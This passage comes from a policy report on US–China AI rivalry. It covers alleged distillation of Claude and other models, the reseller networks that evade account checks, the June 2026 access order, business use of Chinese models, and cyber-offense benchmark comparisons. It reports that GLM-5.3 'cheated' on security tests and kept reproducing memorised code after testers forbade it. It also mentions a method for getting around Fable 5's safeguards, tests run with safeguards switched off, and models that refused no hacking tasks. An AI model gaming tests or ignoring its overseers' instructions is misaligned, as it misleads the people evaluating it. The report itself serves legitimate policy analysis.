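The Chinese government has called the accusations baseless. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed reported the February claims in *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Moonshot had not answered Kratsios when Park (2026) covered his post in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the accusations as a sign of US unease about China's open models and as the start of another round of technology controls.

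Others question whether US companies are in a position to complain. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pointed out that Anthropic had trained its models on internet data without asking permission (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His point is about fairness and doesn't address whether the copying took place. Some Chinese researchers seem to accept that it did. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

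### Does copying explain the narrow gap?

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have followed US ones at such a regular interval that repeated copying is a better explanation than independent innovation. It says the US lead might be far longer than seven months without distillation. But a constant deficit in computing power would also produce a regular lag if both countries kept improving at the same rate. And distillation is only one of several possible reasons the lag is shorter than the compute deficit implies.

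Kimi K3's pattern of strengths and weaknesses might be more revealing. The model came close to the best US models on general tests but did much worse at building cyber attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on Claude's answers. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with hacking, so a company copying Claude would collect few examples of that skill. The British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 had switched off such blocks on the US models, so they measured abilities that a copier could hardly have learned from Claude's answers.

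The theory fits Kimi K3 better than it fits other Chinese models. If displayed abilities were easy to copy, Chinese models should be close to US ones on everything customers can freely ask for. In CAISI's tests, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell far behind GPT-5.5 at rewriting programs and solving abstract puzzles, neither of which US companies withhold. Even in Kimi K3's case, Moonshot may just have put less effort into hacking. CNAS, which regards distillation as a serious threat, acknowledges a similar uncertainty about science and programming, where Chinese models do best. Those skills may be easier to copy, but a company with few chips would also concentrate its work on them.

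Directly measuring how much copying helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS says outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's limited measurements on publicly available distilled models found meaningful gains on particular benchmarks. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent" and does not fully explain Chinese progress. He pointed to published innovations that US researchers recognise and to the large share of Chinese researchers at the leading AI conferences. CNAS argues, in effect, that capable companies in a very competitive market would not go to so much trouble for nothing. Both are probably right, since a method can be well worth the effort and still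 account for only a small part of a model's ability.

### How Z.ai trained GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the most important case against the copying theory. *GLM-5.3*, the company's own description of the model, says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows pre-training. KrASIA reports that the base has 743 billion parameters and that Z.ai trained it further on longer and more realistic software projects. The model had to find a problem, weigh solutions, make changes, check the results and deliver finished work. Z.ai designed some tasks to resemble several days of a senior engineer's work, with access to computing clusters, internal documents and code libraries.

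Training on such long tasks can waste a lot of chip time because some attempts finish much sooner than others. For GLM-5, the earlier model in the series, Z.ai separated generating attempts from learning from them, so the system could keep generating new attempts while it learned from completed ones. *GLM-5* describes this as a drastic improvement in efficiency.

GLM-5.3's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 46.2 to 66.9, and its score on Terminal-Bench 3.0 rose from 4.6 to 28.3. Its score for building working exploits more than doubled, although Z.ai says it did not train the model specifically for cyber security. The chairmen of the House committees themselves cite a US developer's finding that GLM-5.3 was comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. Anthropic had never offered Mythos Preview to the public, so Z.ai could not have copied the skill by querying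 that model through an ordinary account.

Z.ai could still have copied from US models without changing its base model, because worked solutions and grading from a stronger model are most useful in post-training. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports the agencies' claim that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, shortly before it released GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) says the company used synthetic training environments, without saying which models helped create them. Z.ai may have used US models to learn general programming and then developed the hacking skill through its own reinforcement learning. If so, withholding a dangerous skill delays a copier less than The Decoder's theory implies.

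### Whether a copier can overtake its source

A follower that relies on copying gains less from it as it catches up. Suppose that the leader improves by a points a year, that the follower would improve by b points a year without copying, and that copying adds c points a year for each point of the gap. The gap stops changing when:

gap = (a − b) / c

If the leader gains 14 points a year, the recent pace on Epoch's index, two invented followers could trail by the same five points, although one copies heavily and the other mostly does its own work:

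| Follower's own progress (b) | Strength of copying (c) | Steady gap | Gap one year after copying stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | 0.8 | 5 points | 9 points |
| 13 points a year | 0.2 | 5 points | 6 points |

Nobody could tell the heavy copier from the other follower by their test scores until copying stopped. At the frontier's pace, the heavy copier's lag would then grow by more than three months in the first year, and the other's by less than one month. In this model, a follower can overtake the leader only if its own progress is faster, because copying contributes nothing once the gap has closed.

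In practice, copiers can get around this limit in two ways. The first is to copy from several models at once, and the US agencies say Chinese developers try to take the best features of each. If one US model scores 90 in law and 70 in mathematics, and another scores 70 in law and 90 in mathematics, a model that copied both strengths perfectly would average 90, while each original averages 80. The second is to train the copy further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success rather than for resembling its teacher, so the copy can become better than the original. Kimi K3 already beat Claude Fable 5 in Arena's web design votes. A Chinese company could therefore pass US models in particular skills, but a lasting overall lead would require faster research of its own, which is what the chip shortage hinders most.

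### Attempts to close the channel

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In February it said it had tightened checks on the education, security research and start-up accounts that copiers exploited most, and had built software to spot suspicious patterns. A request that may look harmless on its own looks suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it.

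Resellers, known in China as transfer stations, make these checks much less effective. They mix copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers, and one network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once. CNAS found that the top reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had completed over 50,000 transactions, and that another reseller lists the cost of banned accounts among its normal expenses. Copiers can also reach US models through cloud companies, some of which promise not to show customers' requests to the model's developer. If one Chinese company copies an ability into its own model and publishes the weights, others can distil from that model without contacting a US company.

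The September advisory recommended that US companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altered answers could spoil a copier's training data without alerting the copier, but they could also mislead a customer wrongly suspected of copying. Companies have begun to share information, although uncertainty about competition and privacy law slows them.

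The government stepped up its own efforts against copying in 2026. On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible for copying campaigns. The next day Kratsios issued a memorandum that promised companies intelligence about the campaigns. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctioning Moonshot and adding it to a trade blacklist. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration still defended open-weight models and legitimate distillation. In November the House committees were still asking for measures to penalize illicit copying.

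There is little evidence so far of what effect these defences have had, beyond the anonymous source who partly blamed them for the delay to GLM-5.5. If the source is right, copying had mattered to Z.ai and blocking it can work, but one anonymous source is weak evidence for either conclusion.

### The June 2026 order

The strictest way to prevent copying is to stop most people from using a model. The US government briefly did this to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for a different reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that on June 12 the government had ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down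 Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, not about distillation. Reuters later reported that Amazon researchers had found the method. Anthropic said the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

The letter formally required a licence for any foreign access, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not distinguish foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Companies that cannot reliably identify their customers will have the same difficulty keeping copiers out.

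On June 26 Commerce allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again, and the following week it lifted the controls on both models. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, deal with them, and report malicious activity to the government.

The legal basis for such orders is uncertain. The Commerce Department had long held that using software over the internet was not an export, but in its letter it treated access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the department could cite distillation and argue that anyone who can query a model can extract the technology. The article describes this argument as unconvincing because, under the same rules, giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though an engineer can laboriously work out its source code. One Anthropic customer sued to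 overturn the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the option to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

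## What market data show about near-parity in business

Some US companies now run downloaded Chinese models on their own servers for reasons of price and control, although these models trail the best US ones by some months. The order that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 could not have affected those downloaded models. The companies' choices support the view that near-parity is enough for business. But many customers still pay for US models, and on some tasks a single new model can double the success rate.

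### What three companies told Congress

The joint House investigation published in November gives the most detailed account of how US companies use Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

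The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), so the cases cannot show how common such use is. DoorDash's 25 families could have cost as little as $125,000 in all, a small sum for a large company. Airbnb's figures are stronger evidence, because a company that uses a model to answer customers every day would soon notice if the model did the job badly.

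DoorDash has not given up US models either. Its co-founder Andy Fang said in July that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, paired with Claude Fable 5, had beaten a pair of older Anthropic models in internal tests and cost less (杨, 2026, *因使用中国Kimi写代码，美国最大外卖平台 DoorDash 被调查*). DoorDash's software passes the lower-level tasks to Kimi. The company thus finds the Chinese model good enough for those tasks but still buys a frontier model for the rest.

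The House Homeland Security Committee document attributes US businesses' adoption of Chinese models to "cost, customization, and near-frontier performance", and also to the lack of a competitive US open-weight model. The best US open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees had seen, behind six Chinese models. A company that wants to run a model itself cannot choose a closed one such as Claude. Some of China's success with US businesses therefore comes from a gap in what US companies offer, and is weak evidence of how close Chinese models are to the frontier.

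### Why a weaker model can be the better buy

A company that hosts a model itself keeps customers' data on machines it controls and decides when to change versions. Smaller companies can get much of this control from a hosting service. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that many start-ups use Chinese models through hosts such as Featherless, so that user data stays in the United States. Companies can train an open-weight model further on their own past cases, which teaches it their products and rules. On a narrow task, this training can make up for the model being several months behind the leading ones.

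Whether a better model is worth its price depends on what a failure costs. Suppose that a model attempts a job for a price m and succeeds with probability p, and that a person redoes each failed job at a cost h. The expected cost of a finished job is:

cost = m + (1 − p) × h

The dearer model is the better buy only if its extra successes save more than it adds to the price:

(p_dear − p_cheap) × h > m_dear − m_cheap

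The table compares two jobs. The prices and the success rates for summaries are invented. The success rates for freelance projects are close to real results for two recent US models.

| | Summary of a support call | Freelance project |
|---|---|---|
| Dearer model | $0.10, succeeds 99% of the time | $40, succeeds 41% of the time |
| Cheaper model | $0.01, succeeds 97% of the time | $4, succeeds 21% of the time |
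| Cost of a person doing the job | $2 | $500 |
| Expected cost with the dearer model | $0.12 | $335 |
| Expected cost with the cheaper model | $0.07 | $399 |

The cheaper model is the better buy for summaries, even though it fails three times as often. At Airbnb's volume of 250,000 summaries a day, it would save $12,500 a day. For the freelance project, a model that costs ten times as much is still the better buy. The formula assumes that somebody catches each failure. If nobody does, h must also include the damage, which is small for a clumsy summary but can be very large for a fault in a payment system.

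### How much cheaper Chinese models are

Price comparisons usually pair a Chinese model with a US flagship. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens in January 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. An employee of OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, put the discount on Chinese open models at 60 to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

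The discount almost disappears against a small US model. CAISI looked for US models that were about as good as DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks and did not cost much more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. CAISI then compared the cost of running each model on tasks that both had solved. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

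The range is wide partly because the two companies charge for different things:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input, held in a cache | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

DeepSeek charges more than twice as much as the American model for new input but only a fifth as much for input it has recently processed. Counting input alone, V4 Pro is cheaper when more than about 94% of the text is repeated. That suits agents, which resend the same instructions and files at every step. A customer with many short, unrelated questions could pay less for the American model. The bill also depends on how many tokens each model needs to finish a task.

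CAISI left out its two held-out tests for technical reasons, so the comparison mostly covers tasks that the models do about equally well. Even so, it suggests that a business willing to accept a model some months behind the frontier does not have to buy a Chinese one. The US disadvantage is greatest among customers who want to host and modify the model themselves.

Chinese prices may also rise. Luong reports that three provinces have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, and the House committees say leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support. A company that runs downloaded weights in the United States is less exposed to such increases, since it pays for its own chips and electricity.

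### What downloads and traffic show

Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models in the year before the House report. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen. These figures are good evidence of interest in Chinese models, but they don't reliably measure use. Downloads are free, and an automated system may fetch the same file many times. A single copy may serve millions of customers or sit unused after a brief test.

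OpenRouter's traffic data measure actual use. Weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of December 1, 2025, to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models handled 111 of 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, in the week that ended on November 22, their 30th week in a row in the lead. Among US companies on the platform, Chinese models' share of tokens reached about 60% by the summer, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*.

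Token counts exaggerate the importance of agents because agents reread their own work. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告：智能体占79%词元用量，中国厂商占开源模型用量83%* (2026) reports that in October the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for the average request from a human user. In November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 54% of paid spending.

Token counts also don't reflect differences in price. If Chinese models cost 60 to 90% less per token, their 53% of tokens would bring in only 10 to 31% of revenue. Chinese developers have done better in programming, where Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek together took 34% of spending on coding models in the week of November 9, up from about 4% in early December 2025, according to 凤凰网科技's *美媒：开发者转向中国开放模型，OpenAI和Anthropic面临分流压力* (2026). This is the best market evidence for near-parity, because programmers can tell whether code works and these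 customers paid for it. Still, about two thirds of the spending went to other developers, even though customers could have switched models within minutes.

A year ago, data from the same platform seemed to support the opposite conclusion. Tunguz (2025), an investor, relayed OpenRouter's finding that even very large cost differences did not fully shift demand, and that closed models kept their pricing power for critical work. Two months later, open models accounted for more than half of all tokens. Better Chinese models probably explain part of the change, but customers had also become more aware of prices. By June, several US developers had replaced flat subscriptions with per-token charges, and DigitalToday reported that companies including Amazon, Uber and Walmart had capped AI use or steered staff to cheaper models.

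OpenRouter's customers are not typical of businesses in general. They chose a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they probably care more about price than a bank with a yearly contract for a US model. The platform also misses companies that run Chinese models on their own servers. Its figures could therefore overstate or understate the use of Chinese models across the economy. Sales records would not show this missing use, because Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, concedes that reliable data on market share are hard to get.

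Surveys of how widely each country uses AI are no clearer. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites three with different results. In a 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese organisations and 65% of American ones were using generative AI. McKinsey found the two regions level in March 2025, and Microsoft later estimated that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4% in China. The first and last results can both be right, because Microsoft counted individuals, while an organisation counts as a user if one department tries a chatbot. CSIS adds that some of the AI Americans have adopted is Chinese.

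### Work with a ceiling and work without one

For some tasks, a better model is worth almost nothing once the current one does the job well nearly every time. Writing a correct, clear summary of a support call is one such task, as are sorting e-mails, extracting figures from invoices and making routine changes to code. Lindy, a start-up that sells an AI assistant, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says the switch saves millions.

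AI agents are still far from any such ceiling on long projects. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported a best score of 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

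Both of the weaker models were already on sale in October, so a client only a few months behind the frontier would have received about half as many usable projects. All three models are American, and the comparison shows what one generation is worth rather than how Chinese models would do. But a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index in October. If it also matched them on freelance work, then less than three weeks after its release it would have had half the frontier's success rate. Chinese models' poor results in professional tax work suggest it might do worse.

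Better models also keep adding value in work where companies compete with each other, even if the individual tasks are short, because a trading firm or a drug company gains from outperforming its rivals however good the tools already are. Graylin's estimate that 98% of customers would not pay for a small difference may be about right as a share of requests, but it is less convincing as a share of the work's value, because one finished engineering project can be worth more than a hundred thousand summaries.

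Customers also give models longer jobs as the models improve. Agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 19% to 79% in under a year. Customers move tasks that needed a frontier model last year to cheap models, while new demand appears for work that only the best models can do. Near-parity can therefore hold for most existing uses in any given month while demand for the frontier model continues.

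### What lost customers would cost the US lead

The US lead rests largely on computing power, which US developers buy partly with revenue from customers. A developer can charge a premium for a new ability only until a cheaper model matches it. If customers regard Chinese models as equivalent after two months instead of eight, the developer has a quarter of the time to earn back what it spent on that ability. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded with cheaper, less capable products, but by December these had not stopped the shift to open models.

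So far, growth has more than made up for the lost share. Total spending on OpenRouter rose 8.4-fold between early January and the end of November. If spending on coding models grew at the same rate, spending on models from developers other than the three Chinese ones still rose almost sixfold, while their share fell from 96% to 66%. Luong also cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google would invest more than $400 billion in 2026, while Chinese cloud companies' spending would stay near the previous year's level of less than $40 billion. Much of the American money comes from older businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, that Chinese models do not directly threaten.

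Free Chinese weights can reduce the revenue available for the next US model without funding the next Chinese one. When Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, for example, the payment goes to the owner of the servers. That helps explain why Microsoft (2026), which sells cloud computing, joined other companies in arguing in a letter that "not one frontier AI model" but a strong open ecosystem would decide American leadership. According to Hsu, Microsoft is considering a hosted version of DeepSeek as a cheaper option for its Copilot assistant.

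### How far companies depend on Chinese models

The House chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small US carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to provide $5 billion to replace it. CNAS (2026) warns that wide adoption gives Beijing leverage and spreads security flaws even when no one in Beijing takes any action.

DoorDash's evidence suggests weaker dependence. The company estimated that replacing one model in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. Software is easier to replace than radio masts when a good substitute exists, but it is harder to detect because a developer can modify and rename a model and build it into another product, as Anysphere did. The committees therefore want suppliers to list the models inside their products. They also want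 to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk infrastructure.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, doubts that businesses will act without pressure. He told Smalley (2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*) that companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". The formula above partly supports his view, because a company comparing prices will count its own losses from a failure but not the damage to others.

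A company that has downloaded a Chinese model depends on China mainly for the next version, and the terms for new versions are changing. The committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed. Countries with neither a frontier developer nor many chips have fewer alternatives than DoorDash, and CSIS expects low prices to help Chinese models enter developing economies. CSIS also points out that dependence is mutual, because Chinese technology companies rely on American investors and stock exchanges.

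### China's own limits on exports

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreign customers' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

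Under the draft, Airbnb could keep the Qwen models it has. But the Chinese government could stop a developer from installing a restricted new model in a foreign data centre, while still letting it sell access from servers in China. Foreign companies would then have to choose between an ageing copy and a paid service that sends their data to China. Such a rule would bring Chinese developers more revenue per user but remove the privacy and control that attracted many of these users. The promise of simpler licences suggests that Beijing does not want to lose these users.

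A Chinese export ban would do little harm to a company that uses a model for call summaries, because last year's version would do the job almost as well. It would matter more to a company that needs each new improvement, but that company already has the strongest reason to buy from the United States. Beijing would have the most leverage over customers who need steady improvement and cannot get or afford US models.

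## What cyber tests show about a lag of a few months

Computer security always involves an opponent, and it is the security field in which outsiders can most directly measure the gap between US and Chinese models. Testers can set up flawed software or an imitation company network on isolated machines, give every model the same task, and see which ones break in. Battle planning is much harder to test this way because the result depends on how a real enemy behaves.

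### Skill tasks and simulated networks

Testers mainly use two designs, skill tasks and cyber ranges. In a skill task, a model gets one self-contained problem and either solves it or fails. These tasks take few resources to run, so a laboratory can set dozens of them at several levels of difficulty. A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to carry out an attack by itself through many dependent steps. Ranges are closer to real operations, but experts have to build each one, and most results come from only a few ranges.

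Skill tasks also differ in what they measure. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills an attacker needs, which are finding a flaw in software and building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. In June, Epoch knew of no public test of finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, but on some tests of exploit-building those models still scored well below the maximum. Most of the available scores are therefore better evidence about exploiting flaws than about finding them.

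### Four to seven months

The broadest published comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested the two open-weight models it thought most likely to lead in cyber security, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Each model had five attempts at each of 70 skill tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI rates 18 tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years in the field. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

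AISI tested long attacks on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model.

From these results AISI put the lag at four to seven months. Its internal tests had given six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag has probably shrunk, although the two ranges overlap and the newer one comes from only two models. AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has few of them, and because a model that stalls halfway may lack a hacking skill or may just lose track of a long task. Separate tests by CAISI support the lower figure. In those tests GLM-5.2 matched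 Opus 4.6 in cyber security, a lag of four months, compared with six months for its general ability.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not adapt its test software for them. A hostile intelligence service would do that work, and could also train the downloaded weights further.

The Chinese models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on skill tasks that both models always solved.

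An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro 71 times for the price of one run with Opus. If each run had a 1% chance of success, 71 independent runs would give a 51% chance that at least one worked. But real attempts are not fully independent, and each failure on a live network gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

### Kimi K3 against the best US models

A joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, published on July 23, looked much better for the United States. It used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The score is the average share of 16 milestones it reaches on the way to a complete exploit. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker can run any program on the target.

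Most figures in the table come from UK AISI and CAISI. The US average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| | Best US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Most severe outcome, out of 41 tasks | About 20 | 0 | – |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |
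| Full attacks completed in ten runs | 6 and 7 | 1 | – |

Kimi K3 often got part of the way to an exploit but never finished one, while the best US models succeeded about half the time. Because the test had only 41 tasks, Kimi K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, so a user who kept trying might occasionally get a complete exploit. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 fully succeeded once, and the two institutes concluded from this that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it initial access.

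Despite this wide capability gap, Kimi K3 probably lagged US models by only three to five months when it was released in mid-July. It beat GLM-5.2, which CAISI had matched to a US model from February, but fell short of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The gap was so large because US models had improved so fast in the meantime. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview reached the most severe outcome on 21 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the next best model at the time reached it on two.

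The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A US security service with special access to American models could expect roughly the US advantage measured in the tests. A criminal with an ordinary account could not expect that advantage, and might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger US model that refuses.

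### GLM-5.3 two months later

In September the evidence seemed to point the other way. On September 17 CAISI judged Z.ai's new GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On September 29 Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 had succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts at building exploits (12.2%), compared with 56 (13.7%) for Mythos Preview. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

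Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios reported that Z.ai planned to hold back the weights for two more weeks while it tested its safety controls. The lag in this skill was therefore a little over four months between the announcements, and almost five months from Anthropic's announcement to the planned release of Z.ai's weights.

Anthropic has an interest in raising alarm about Chinese open-weight models, which compete with its own models. But in reporting this finding, it also admitted that a competitor had nearly caught up with a model it had presented as exceptional. Japan's AI safety institute also found a large improvement. GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

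The July and September findings are compatible. The two institutes compared Kimi K3 with the best US models of the same month, which measures the capability gap. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, which is better evidence of the lag.

Moonshot and Z.ai had also focused on different things. Axios reported that Z.ai had let GLM-5.3 practise finding flaws in controlled environments, although the company has said that it did not train the model specifically for cyber security. The success rates in the two tests are also not directly comparable. Mythos Preview completed about half of the ExploitBench tasks but succeeded in only 14% of the 410 attempts in Anthropic's test, so Anthropic must have used harder tasks or counted successes more strictly.

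US models had improved by September. Epoch AI reports that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios from the security company Irregular, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. According to Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported in August, GLM-5.3 was better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them, scoring 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench.

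### How much depends on the test

Irregular ran GLM-5.3 on 13 of its scenarios. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Among closed models, Irregular had first seen this kind of progress with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3's 23% (three of 13) cannot be compared with Mythos Preview's 29.2%, because a scenario counted for GLM-5.3 if a single run succeeded, while the Mythos Preview figure is an average over all runs.

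Irregular also found a weakness in tests that use real software. In a separate exercise, testers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot a change without much skill at finding unknown flaws. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when the testers forbade it. Closed models use memory in the same way, so it is unclear whether this makes the gap look smaller or larger. It probably makes every model look better at finding flaws than it is.

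Epoch AI has also built a cyber version of its capability index from about fifteen tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have caught up with Mythos Preview in building exploits but not in cyber skills overall.

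Even so, it caught up in that skill faster than past progress suggested. Epoch had estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. If Chinese models had stayed on their old trend, six months behind the US one, they would have needed about 13 months to match Mythos Preview.

On December 8 AISI published results from three new cyber ranges, which have basic defences such as real-time antivirus software. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June. On a range called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Ten attempts each are too few to show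 which model is better. Kimi K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version of the range, and neither model completed the hardest of the three.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that each successful attack with the Chinese model cost about $42. The model refused none of AISI's tasks. Moonshot had said it reduced the model's hacking skills before publishing the weights in November. If AISI tested the published version, the model kept much of its hacking skill despite that reduction.

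| Tester and type of test | Chinese model | US level it matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
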